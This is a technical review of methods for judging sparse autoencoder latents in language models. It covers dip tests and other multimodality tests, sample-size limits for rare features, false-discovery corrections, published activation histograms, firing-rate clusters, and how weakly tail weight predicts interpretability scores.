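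Two Gaussians would also get a better BIC than one for many distributions without a feature. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a biology paper, warns that this will generally happen when a single group has a skewed distribution. Heavy tails have the same effect. If a few activation vectors are much longer than the rest, two Gaussians centred near zero with different widths will get a better BIC than one along almost any direction.

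A likelihood-ratio test of one Gaussian against a mixture of two also tests for Gaussian shape rather than for the number of modes. Its standard chi-squared calibration fails too. When the second component has zero weight, its position has no effect on the data, which breaks an assumption behind the chi-squared result. The usual remedy is to simulate from the fitted single Gaussian, but this corrects only the calibration.

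### Which values to test

*Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (MIT, 2012) defines a unimodal distribution as one that can have a point mass, a single value with positive probability, only at its mode. A ReLU latent that responds to noise fits this definition because its activations have a large spike at zero followed by a falling density. A JumpReLU latent doesn't fit it, because its activations never fall between zero and its threshold. With enough tokens, the dip test would therefore reject unimodality for every JumpReLU latent that fires, even one that fires only on noise.

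Dropping the zeros creates the opposite problem, because a nearly perfect latent has only one mode among its positive activations and would fail the test.

Pre-activations avoid both problems, because they include both humps and have no artificial gap. One can still discard the lowest values, since cutting a unimodal distribution at a fixed point leaves it unimodal. The cut-off has to be low enough to keep part of the main hump's slope. TopK's cut-off varies between tokens, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

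Repeated values can also produce a significant dip. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses contexts of 256 tokens that each begin with the same start-of-text marker. Nothing comes before the marker, so its activation vector is always the same, and one token in 256 has an identical pre-activation in any direction we test. Unless that value is at the main peak, it alone produces a dip of about 0.002, which is enough for significance with about 65,000 tokens. We should leave out the marker and any duplicated passages.

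Rounding creates smaller ties. The *multimode* package breaks them by adding random noise of up to half the smallest gap between values.

### Rare features need enormous samples

If a mixture's main component is unimodal and its smaller component has weight p, the dip is at most p/2, however far apart the humps are. This is because replacing the smaller component with an extremely wide, flat one centred on the main mode makes the mixture unimodal. The flat component's cumulative curve is close to one half wherever there are data, so the replacement shifts the mixture's cumulative curve by no more than about p/2 at any point.

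A feature that is on for one token in a thousand can therefore produce a dip of at most 0.0005. The 5% cut-off, 0.5/√n, falls to this level only when n reaches a million. If the humps overlap, the dip is smaller and the test needs more tokens. The figures below give the sample size at which the expected dip reaches the cut-off, for p = 0.001 and a Gaussian background.

| Strength of the feature | Dip | Independent tokens needed |
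|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0000055 | 8 billion |
| 6 | 0.00006 | 65 million |
| 8 | 0.00017 | 8 million |
| So strong that the humps don't overlap | 0.0005 | 1 million |

Strength 5 takes so many tokens to detect because the valley is only 13% lower than the second peak. Almost all the tokens are in the main hump, where they count towards the total without adding evidence of a second mode.

Discarding low values greatly reduces the number of tokens the test needs. If we keep only pre-activations above 3.5 background standard deviations, about 0.12% of tokens remain, and most of them contain the feature. The same small valley then produces a dip of about 0.005, which the test can detect with about 11,000 of the remaining tokens. That corresponds to about ten million tokens before the cut, 800 times fewer than the test needs without a cut. The cut-off has to be chosen on other data, because trying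 several on the same data and keeping the best would produce false positives.

Many latents fire too rarely even for this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that, in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents per layer fired no more than 200 times in a sample of ten million tokens, and 15% never fired. A feature present on 200 of ten million tokens has a dip of at most 0.00001, so the test on all tokens would need at least 2.5 billion of them.

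These counts assume independent tokens. If each passage of Korean text activated a feature on 50 tokens in a row, 10,000 active tokens would come from only 200 passages. Activation values are likely to be similar within a passage, so a single long document could create its own bump. One remedy is to keep only one randomly chosen token above the cut-off from each document. Another is to calibrate the test by resampling whole documents.

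### Large samples make trivial bumps significant

With a billion tokens, the cut-off for the dip falls to about 0.000016. A separate clump of three or four tokens in every 100,000 could push the dip above that, and one common phrase in the training text could supply that many.

In large samples, the dip test can reject unimodality because of a second peak that is real but too small to matter. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) illustrates this with two similar-looking samples, each with such a peak. The test rejected unimodality in the sample of 100,000 values but not in the sample of 1,000. The paper also states that large samples lead the test to reject distributions that really are unimodal, but its simulations don't support this. For Gaussian data, the rejection rate was 0.3% in samples of 20 to 50 values and zero in all larger ones.

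One proposed score standardises the dip by subtracting its average for uniform samples and dividing by its standard deviation. A score above 1.85 is significant at roughly the 5% level. For very large datasets, the score is averaged over many small random subsets, for example 30 subsets of 100 values each.

Subsets this small would miss most genuine features. If a feature is on for one token in a thousand, 90% of subsets of 100 tokens contain no token where it is on. For SAEs, it would be better to keep the full sample and set minimums in advance for the size of the second hump and the depth of the valley. The minimum hump size has to be a low share of tokens, because a genuine feature can be as rare as a trivial phrase. It is therefore important to look at which tokens are in the hump.

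### Real modes that have little to do with features

Some second modes are large and real but don't indicate a genuine feature. In a language model's early layers, the activation vector depends mostly on the current token, so all commas have similar projections onto any given direction, as do all instances of "the". Projections onto a direction that matches no feature could therefore have a separate mode for each very common token. This may be why Gao and colleagues noticed that latents' activations often have multiple modes, especially in early layers, although they call the observation anecdotal.

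To check whether a second mode comes from a single common token, such as the comma, one can subtract the average pre-activation for each token type and repeat the test. But this would also remove a genuine feature that depends only on the token, such as one for Arabic script. It is safer to count the token types in the second mode. A mode caused by commas would contain one type, while one caused by an Arabic-script feature should contain many. A genuine feature for a single token would still look suspicious under this check.

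A second mode can also come from a second concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a single neuron's activations in a Llama model often form a different Gaussian-like hump for each concept, with limited overlap. These were ordinary neurons, not SAE latents, but a latent that mixes two concepts could behave the same way.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applies similar caution to a different measurement, a latent's effects on the model's output across contexts. It fits mixtures to these effects and accepts a mixture only if its groups are more coherent than the data as a whole and remain stable under resampling. It warns that even groups that pass these tests may reflect prompt templates or token positions and don't establish that the latent is polysemantic.

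### Testing a whole dictionary

If all 131,072 latents in a dictionary had unimodal activation distributions, a correctly calibrated test at the 5% level would wrongly reject unimodality for about 6,550 of them. The dip test would probably produce far fewer false positives because it is very conservative on distributions with a clear peak, but better-calibrated tests would produce more of them.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014), which runs the dip test on every variable in a dataset, also divides by the number of data points. With ten million tokens, this would lower the level to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

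Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the latents that pass, is more practical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05k/m

The k latents with the smallest p-values pass. If 2,000 latents pass, the cut-off is about 0.0008, and on average no more than about 100 of them should be false alarms. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Latents that respond to the same tokens may not meet this condition. A version that allows any dependence divides the cut-off by about 12 for a dictionary of this size. (Knockoffs, which compare each variable with an artificial decoy, are another way to control the false discovery rate.)

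Estimating small p-values by simulation also takes a lot of computation. With 500 simulated samples per latent, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. No latent would then pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure unless at least 5,200 latents reached that minimum. The published dip table goes down to 0.00001, so 27 latents at that value would be enough. It therefore makes sense to screen with the dip test and run long simulations only for latents near the cut-off.

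A false alarm here is a unimodal latent that the test classifies as multimodal. These corrections don't affect real modes caused by commas, repeated text or a second concept.

### A procedure for a latent

A search found no published studies that apply any of these tests to an SAE latent's activations. Graham and colleagues label a few latents bimodal, and their study might be an exception if they used a formal test to choose those latents. Engels and colleagues' mixture index is closely related, but they applied it to clusters of latents and did not test for a second mode.

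The following procedure is therefore untested on SAEs:

1. Collect pre-activations from documents that the SAE did not train on. Remove start-of-text markers and duplicated passages, then divide the documents into two halves.
2. Use the first half to choose a cut-off on the upper slope of the main hump, well below any suspected second hump. Set a minimum size for the second hump and a minimum depth for the valley.
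3. In the second half, keep one random token above the cut-off from each document. Run the dip test, followed by the excess-mass test with the newer calibration if the result is close.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values for the whole dictionary.
5. Repeat the test on random directions in the same layer. If many of them also pass, a second mode is weak evidence that a latent is special.
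6. For each latent that passes, read tokens from the second hump and count the token types and documents they come from.

When a latent fails the test, it helps to estimate the smallest hump the test could have detected with the available tokens. If a latent fires 200 times in ten million tokens, failing the test is almost no evidence about whether its feature is genuine.

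## Activation histograms and firing rates in published dictionaries

Most of what researchers know about the shape of latents' activation distributions comes from looking at histograms. The most detailed ones date from 2023, and they show which tokens a latent fires on more clearly than how many modes its distribution has.

### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script. They scored each token by how likely it is in Arabic-script text relative to the training data overall, then coloured the latent's histogram by that score. Arabic made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5.

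Even the weakest active tokens were therefore about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token. Some of the other 75% may also have come from Arabic text, because the score counts punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic.

The share should rise like this for any feature that stands out from interference, whether or not it has a second mode. The on/off and graded features from earlier are each present on one token in a thousand, with a mean strength of 5. For the on/off feature, the share of tokens that contain the feature climbs from 25% to 98% as the projection goes from 3.7 to 4.7 background standard deviations. For the graded feature, which has only one mode, the same climb happens between 3.8 and 5.0. So the Arabic figures are good evidence that the latent tracks Arabic script, but they aren't evidence of whether the feature is on/off or graded.

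Bricken and colleagues refer to a "main Arabic mode" when they compare this latent's activations with those of a similar latent from another network. They apparently saw a cluster of strong activations but didn't test whether a dip separates it from the weaker ones.

The latent also misses some Arabic tokens. In random samples, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent fired on each. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the latent typically fires only on the last one. These misses are hidden in the histogram's spike at zero, as are the gaps that absorption leaves.

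### DNA, Hebrew and base64

The same paper compares the activations of three other latents with simple rules for recognising each latent's subject. The correlations are below.

| Latent | Correlation | Strong activations | Main reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | All 10 sampled examples above 6 were DNA | The rule rejects DNA that contains spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic | 0.74 | 98% Arabic above 5 | Other latents cover some Arabic tokens, and weak activations include other text |
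| Hebrew | 0.55 | Mostly Hebrew | Another latent covers the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Mostly base64 | The rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own |

The DNA latent shows that a coloured histogram can make a latent look less specific than it is. Many of its weak activations fell on text that the rule did not recognise as DNA, so the lower part of the histogram looked impure. But Bricken and colleagues read examples where the latent and the rule disagreed, and found that the latent was right in all but two. For example, it correctly fired on the string "TGG AGT", which the rule rejected because of the space. It also fired on the "5'-" that often comes just before a DNA sequence, and turning the latent off there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

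The rule's scores were bimodal because a string of text usually either looks like DNA or doesn't. They would be bimodal even if the latent responded to DNA in a graded way.

Weak activations are usually harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues divided the activation ranges of 162 sampled latents and neurons into 11 equal intervals and had an annotator rate examples from each interval without knowing which came from latents. Examples from higher intervals fitted the annotator's interpretation better. They suggest, as one explanation, that a latent's direction may be at a slight angle to the feature it is supposed to match.

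*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found the same pattern for four latents in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Another model rated about 1,000 activations of each latent, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. Many weak activations still involved related ideas or a more general version of the concept. Setting weak activations to zero made the latents more specific without much loss of reconstruction accuracy.

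Rounding also opens a gap above zero, which makes a latent look more on/off than it is. Plotting only the strongest activations has the same effect. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that some of its own plots may show an illusory gap for this reason.

### Second modes in the output weights

The clearest second modes that Bricken and colleagues describe for these latents are in their logit weights, not their activations. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's later weights to get one logit weight for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how much the latent raises or lowers the odds of that token coming next.

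The small group of tokens that the Arabic latent strongly favours forms a second mode, separate from the main hump near zero. The DNA and Hebrew latents have similar groups. The base64 latent has one too, but the transition is more gradual because many base64 fragments also appear in ordinary text. For example, "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French.

A histogram of logit weights counts each vocabulary token once, however often the token appears in text. It would look the same whether the latent's activations were all equal or varied smoothly from weak to strong. A second mode in the logit weights is therefore not evidence of a second mode in the activations.

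The reasoning behind activation histograms and logit weight histograms is similar, though. Bricken and colleagues attribute the central hump of logit weights to interference between features, and the separate group to what the latent actually does. This group also avoids the circularity that affects activations, because SAE training doesn't use the model's outputs and so can't have selected for it.

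### Multiple modes and the first-token latent

Gao and colleagues remark anecdotally that latents' activations often have multiple modes, but they give no count and don't compare these latents with single-mode ones. If multiple modes are common, they can identify genuine features only if artifacts mostly lack them, and the remark provides no evidence about that. Their SAEs also used TopK, whose changing threshold can produce a hump from pure noise.

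Gao and colleagues describe a latent with a multimodal activation distribution. It appeared repeatedly in SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and it responds to the first token of a context. Its most common activation is between 14.6 and 14.8, and these large values always occur at the first token. Most of its activations are much smaller, occur at later tokens and have no obvious meaning. They suspect that the small values are interference with the direction for first position.

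This is the closest published match to the on/off picture, because a token either comes first in its context or doesn't, and the activation strength barely varies among tokens that do. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so about 1.6% of tokens come first. The latent is active on about 30% of tokens, so only about one in 20 active tokens is a first token. First tokens can still form the tallest peak in the histogram because their activations fall in a narrow range.

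A shape test would probably pass this latent, and that would be the correct result. In GPT-2 Small, activation vectors at the first position are more than ten times as long as elsewhere in most layers, and Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that links these vectors to how the model directs its attention. But someone who read a random sample of the latent's active tokens would find about 95% of them meaningless. A shape test and an interpretability check can therefore give opposite results for the same latent.

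The first-token latent also always seems to have an opposite latent, whose decoder direction points almost exactly the other way. The opposite latent fires less often and appears uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that it results from a training failure and cancels spurious activations of the first-token latent.

This pair shows a problem with counting modes in projections. Projecting data onto the opposite direction mirrors the histogram, so if one latent has two modes, the other does too. A test such as the dip test would pass both, although one is probably an artifact. The test should therefore also require the smaller mode to be on the positive side.

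Of the two latents that fired even more often in these SAEs, one becomes more active later in the context and the other becomes more active earlier, except at the first position. Position is a real variable, but it changes gradually, so there is no reason to expect either latent to have a gap between off and on.

### How training changes the histogram

If features were simply on or off, we could force latents to be on or off too. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by replacing every activation that survived TopK with 1, in both SAEs and transcoders. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a network from its input.

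The motivation was a familiar problem, that a latent's weak activations can be unrelated to its strong ones. In an ordinary transcoder for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, one latent fired inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, but lower down it fired on varied text unrelated to code.

To score a latent, a language model wrote a description of it from 40 examples, then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated it. The main results for SmolLM2-135M were averages over three training runs. Binary latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones in every layer tested. But when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired, the ordinary latents scored slightly higher.

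The reason was a group of binary latents that fired extremely often and had low scores. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. A few such latents can dominate an average weighted by firing rate. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and another fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.40.

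Quirke and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. In a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents still scored higher after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one scoring method and 0.70 against 0.67 on another, but that comparison used only one training run.

Binary latents also reconstructed activations less accurately. The transcoders that used them could learn a different output size for each latent, so they could represent features that always have the same strength. The loss of accuracy therefore suggests that differences in strength carry information about the network's activations. Some of those differences could come from blending or absorption in the SAE rather than from graded features.

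The very frequent latents are the most important result for a shape test. Every binary latent has exactly two possible values, so its activations are as bimodal as possible. But some of these latents are uninterpretable, and they have two modes only because the researchers required it.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* includes an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty. One of its latents responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". In a sample of 128,000 activations, 99% were smaller than 0.00002, and the rest formed a long tail. Other latents had distributions of roughly the same shape, sometimes with a longer or denser tail. So a sharp peak and a heavy tail can appear without a sparsity penalty to encourage them.

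This weakens the circularity objection only slightly, because a bilinear latent is built from products of projections, and multiplication creates heavy tails by itself. For example, the product of two independent Gaussian variables has an excess kurtosis of 6, although each variable has an excess kurtosis of 0.

The number of latents allowed per token also affects the distribution of projections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 10, 200, 750 or 2,000 active latents per token. For each SAE, they plotted the projections onto all decoder directions in one histogram. A wide hump around zero suggests that the directions mix correlated features. The hump was wide at 10 and 2,000 active latents and much narrower at 200.

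At 750 the hump was narrower still, but a second large hump appeared above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become more monosemantic while others had started mixing features, although the second hump should be a good sign according to the histogram test. Their histogram combines thousands of latents, so it doesn't show whether any single latent had two humps.

### Separating concepts with labels

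Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared activation distributions for different concepts, using five datasets with labels such as parts of speech, emotions and news topics. In the latents they plotted, the activations for each news topic were roughly Gaussian. Some latents had almost the same distribution for every topic, while others had clearly separate ones.

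They turned this into a score from 0 to 1. Let f₁ to fₖ be a latent's distributions for k concepts, M their average, and H the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a value is. Then

score = √([H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if all the concepts have the same distribution and 1 if none of the distributions overlap. For Gemma 2 2B, the average score was between 0.31 and 0.41 for ordinary neurons, depending on the dataset. It was between 0.43 and 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and between 0.45 and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

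Computing the score requires labels because it depends on which concept each activation came from. Suppose a latent's activation histogram has two humps. If one hump contains sports stories and the other contains business stories, the score is close to 1. If both topics are divided equally between the humps, the score is 0. The unlabeled histogram is the same in both cases.

Conversely, if two equally common concepts have Gaussian distributions with centres two standard deviations apart, the combined histogram has only one mode, but the score is about 0.70, as high as almost any of the SAE averages.

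Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a latent can count as monosemantic if it responds to several concepts at clearly different strengths. Under the stricter definition used here, such a latent is polysemantic, and each extra mode suggests another concept. A high score helps tell the concepts apart, but it doesn't show that the latent represents only one.

Part of the SAEs' advantage may also come from sparsity. The score is automatically 1 when only one of the labelled concepts activates a latent, which should happen far more often in an SAE than among ordinary neurons. On parts of speech, the average rose from 0.34 for neurons to 0.54 for the smaller SAE. If 30% of latents scored 1 for this reason and the rest separated concepts no better than neurons, the average would also rise to 0.54.

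Across models and datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.77 with how well researchers could remove one concept while leaving others alone, using methods that suppress only some of a latent's activations. Each data point is an average over a whole layer or SAE, so the correlation doesn't show that the score can identify good individual latents.

### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues used histograms of firing rates across a dictionary to judge how well an SAE had trained. Many of these histograms had the two clusters described earlier. Almost all latents in the higher cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the ultralow cluster were.

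The clusters were often perfectly separate in small experiments but overlapped in large dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty. Even then, Bricken and colleagues could separate them by also using each latent's bias and the match between its encoder and decoder directions. In one dictionary, the higher cluster seemed to split in two, around firing rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and they hadn't worked out why.

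In a replication that Bricken and colleagues summarise alongside their own results, Nanda found that nearly all the latents in the cluster of rarely firing latents had the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of them fired. Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant.

Training another SAE with a different random seed produced the same direction, which suggests that the direction reflects something in the network. But when Nanda trained an SAE whose latents had to be perpendicular to it, another rare cluster formed around a new direction. Dense latents behaved differently, as Sun and colleagues found that removing the dense latents' subspace suppressed the formation of new ones. Perhaps the training method causes the rare cluster to form, and the network determines which direction its latents share.

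Bricken and colleagues also concluded that the cluster was an artifact of training. They found that longer training made more of the rare latents stop firing entirely, so many may already have been in the process of stopping. An L1 penalty discourages latents that do nothing useful from firing, but they can take a long time to stop completely.

Gao and colleagues did not find the cluster in their TopK SAEs, where the log firing rates had a single, roughly Gaussian peak. They used no L1 penalty, initialized the encoder and decoder with matching directions, and added a training loss to revive dead latents. They also trained on different models, so we can't tell which change removed the cluster.

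In their sample of 15 million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in ten million would fire only once or twice, so a cluster at that rate would be hard to detect. But Nanda's rare latents mostly fired at rates just below one in ten thousand, or up to 1,500 times in a sample of that size, so a similar cluster would have been obvious.

More recently, Simon and colleagues found they could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, but for many protein and vision models, most latents died even with the best settings. In the protein model ESM3, the same SAE design left more than 80% of latents dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

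### What a firing rate can identify

A low firing rate does not by itself make a latent an artifact. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between firing rate and interpretability. One of its most interpretable latents, which responds to a raised diaphragm on one side, had an F1 score of 0.97 but fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%. That firing rate is still more than 300 times the one-in-a-million limit that Bricken and colleagues used for ultralow-density latents.

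A fixed limit on firing rate that removes only unusual latents from a small dictionary might remove many ordinary ones from a large dictionary, because latents in larger dictionaries tend to fire less often. If a TopK SAE allows 32 active latents per token, the average firing rate is one in 64 with 2,048 latents and one in 4,096 with 131,072. Gao and colleagues found that the most common firing rate also fell as dictionaries grew.

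An upper limit on firing rate can also exclude genuine features. Graham and colleagues discarded latents that fired on more than 2% of tokens or less than 0.001% when choosing them for their benchmark. The lower limit would exclude the rarest latents, most of which are probably artifacts, but the upper limit would exclude the first-token latent, which has the clearest on/off signal of any latent described here.

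Two clusters of firing rates don't show how many modes any one latent's activations have. The on/off and graded features from earlier each occur on one token in a thousand, so latents that detected them perfectly would fall in the same bar of a firing-rate histogram, even though projections onto the on/off feature have two modes and projections onto the graded feature have one. A dictionary could also have two clusters of firing rates even if every latent's activations had a single mode.

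The rare latents also fire too seldom to show much about the shape of their activation distributions. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, each of the 292 ultralow-density latents fired on fewer than 100 of the 100 million tokens sampled. Pre-activations would provide more data, but in a dictionary like Nanda's they would reveal little about individual latents, because latents with the same encoder direction have pre-activation histograms of the same shape, apart from shift and scale. A shape test would therefore give nearly the same result for about 60% of the dictionary, so those thousands of results could not be treated as independent.

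## Tail weight and interpretability scores

Tail weight is a single number, so researchers can compare it with interpretability scores across hundreds of directions without reading histograms. Heavy-tailed directions tend to be easier to interpret, but the measured correlation is weak among SAE latents. A direction that is easy to interpret also isn't necessarily a genuine feature.

### The 2023 correlations

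Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on Pythia-70M, a small language model. To score a latent, they ran it on 50,000 passages of 64 tokens and showed GPT-4 five passages with strong activations. GPT-4 wrote a description, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's activation on every token of ten other passages, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

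They expected heavy tails to matter because interference should be roughly Gaussian, so a feature should stand out by its tail. An appendix reports how the scores correlate with the skew and kurtosis of each latent's activations, but its text and table disagree:

| Property | Correlation in the text | Correlation in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Skew | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Kurtosis | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so skew explains about 4% of the variance in interpretability scores, and kurtosis explains 2% to 6%, depending on which figure is right. If kurtosis and the scores were both normally distributed, then of two latents picked at random, the one with higher kurtosis would have the higher score 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

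Even this weak correlation may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent that varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 passages. The passages contain 3.2 million tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in a million would fire about three times. The sample therefore left out the ultralow-density latents, which have the highest kurtosis and are almost never interpretable.

The scoring method alone could also produce a correlation between tail weight and score. Suppose a latent is active on 55 of the 640 tokens in the ten passages, strongly on five of them and with an activation of 1 on the other 50, and the description accounts for only the five strong activations. The score is 0.96 if the strong activations are 10, but 0.53 if they are 2. The description misses the same 50 tokens in both cases, but scores much higher when the tail is heavier.

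An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes another problem with mixing strong and random passages. Some directions have high values throughout certain passages, such as those full of numbers. A description like "numeric values" then scores well because it separates these passages from random ones, even if it doesn't predict variation within a passage. In one layer, the learned directions beat every alternative on strong passages alone and on random passages alone, but not on the mixture. The 2023 correlations use scores from the mixture.

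### Searching for heavy tails directly

Independent component analysis (ICA) has no sparsity penalty and searches for non-Gaussian directions outright. Liu and Han applied it to language models in four steps:

1. Scale every activation vector to length one.
2. Subtract the average vector.
3. Whiten the data, which means transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and different axes are uncorrelated.
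4. Rotate the axes until the projections onto them are as non-Gaussian as possible.

After whitening, all directions have the same spread, so they differ only in the shapes of their distributions. The fourth step measures shape with the average of log cosh z instead of kurtosis. For large z, log cosh z grows only in proportion to z. A token at 20 standard deviations adds about 19 to the sum of log cosh z but 160,000 to the sum of fourth powers, so extreme tokens have much less influence on the search.

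ICA often fails to converge. Liu and Han ran it on a million activations from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and it converged fully in eight layers when they scaled the vectors and in two when they didn't.

In the kurtosis comparison described earlier, ICA directions had even heavier tails than SAE decoder directions in all three models, which mainly confirms that ICA's search worked. The comparison also favours ICA because it used the ICA directions used to read a component's value, which tilt away from other components to cancel their interference. For the SAE, Liu and Han tested the decoder directions, although the encoder directions are the ones that do this job.

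Heavier tails didn't make ICA directions more interpretable than SAE latents in the 2023 experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found their SAE latents far more interpretable than ICA directions in early layers and about equally interpretable in layer 4. Liu and Han argue that earlier studies underestimated ICA because they used standard software that works poorly on language-model activations.

In one study, annotators labelled 150 components, 50 chosen at random from each model. For each component, they read the tokens with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and tested it on new prompts. One component scored about 22 standard deviations on the word "after" but only 1 on "when" in the same position. The annotators had high confidence in 127 labels, medium confidence in 8 and low confidence in 7, and could not interpret the other 8 components. A second expert checked the high-confidence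 labels and fully supported 121 of them and partly supported the other 6.

Nobody labelled random directions or SAE latents in the same way, so we can't tell how much of this 85% success rate is due to heavy tails. But Liu and Han list each component's excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight. The median is 24 for the 127 high-confidence components and 1.0 for the 15 with low confidence or no interpretation. Nine of the ten components with an excess kurtosis below 2 are among those 15.

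This is better evidence for kurtosis than the 2023 correlations, but it mostly shows that nearly Gaussian directions are hard to interpret. Heavy-tailed directions can be hard to interpret too, since two of the 15 have values of 75 and 184. A cut-off of 2 would also probably do worse on new components, because it was chosen by looking at these ones.

A heavy tail also doesn't show that a direction is the one the network uses. The SAE decoder direction closest to the "after" component has a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with it, an angle of about 64 degrees. Yet that decoder direction's latent was the most active on the token where the "after" component was strongest. If a feature has a strength of 20 background standard deviations, a direction 64 degrees away still picks up about 9, which is easily enough to produce a heavy tail.

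### Heavy tails and short contexts

Liu and Han suggest that heavy-tailed components are easier to label because they depend on less context. They cut each component's strongest examples down to the last 1 to 11 tokens, and recorded the shortest length at which the component still ranked among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Each component's average length had a Spearman correlation with its excess kurtosis of between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models.

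The top-15 rule may exaggerate the relationship. All components have the same variance after whitening, so heavy-tailed ones reach higher peaks. On one of the test prompts, a score of about 2 ranked 14th. At that level, a component that peaks at 22 could lose 90% of its score and still count as recovered, while one that peaks at 6 could lose only two thirds.

The labelled components do fit the pattern, though. In Gemma 2 2B, 16 of the high-confidence components, including those for "data" and "have", need only the current token, and their median excess kurtosis is about 43. Another 14, including those for immigration policy and computer security, need four or more tokens on average, and their median is about 8.

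Kurtosis may therefore measure how closely a direction is tied to particular tokens. An annotator can see at once that a component fires on "data", but has to read whole passages to notice that another fires on discussions of immigration. This difference would explain why heavy-tailed directions get better labels, but it has little to do with whether they are genuine, because a network may represent the topic of a passage as directly as it represents the current word.

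A strict filter on tail weight would discard many context-dependent features. Requiring an excess kurtosis above 20 would remove 10 of the 14 context-dependent components in Gemma 2 2B, including those for immigration policy and computer security, but only 5 of the 16 token-bound ones. Annotators had labelled all 30 components with high confidence. A cut-off of 2 would remove only one of them.

### Other properties that predict interpretability

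Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how closely latents are tied to tokens. For each latent, they calculated the token entropy

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activations that fall on token type t. A latent that fires on only one token type has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on 50 types has an entropy of 3.9. Low entropy was a strong predictor of high interpretability scores among the 3,072 latents they examined in each of two SAEs. Latents also scored better if they tended to fire only once in a passage. Both results support the idea that token-bound latents are easier to describe, this time without measuring tails.

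Higher mean activation and lower firing rate were also associated with better scores in that study. But in *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that latents that fired more often scored better in SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, although the correlation was fairly weak. They measured interpretability by how similar a latent's 20 most activating images were according to another model.

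The scoring method may explain this too. The score covers the 20 images on which a latent fires most strongly, which are the top 1% for a latent that fires on 2,000 images but include weak activations for one that fires on only 20. The radiology study described earlier found no correlation between firing rate and interpretability. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost no frequent latents were clearly interpretable in an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures.

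Peak activation was a much better predictor for CLIP. Across 17,455 latents, the average activation on the 20 strongest images had a correlation of 0.75 with the interpretability score, so it explained about 56% of the variance, around ten times as much as kurtosis explained in 2023, even using the higher figure. But the score and the predictor come from the same 20 images, and neither depends on the latent's activations on other images. A latent whose strongest images share a clear subject would still score well if its weaker activations were unrelated to that subject.

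All these results are correlations. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) comes closer to an experiment by adding two penalties to TopK SAEs. One penalises the values that TopK discards and barely changes the kept activations, while the other changes the distribution of kept activations much more. The first penalty improved interpretability more, which is not what we would expect if concentrating activation in a few large values made latents interpretable.

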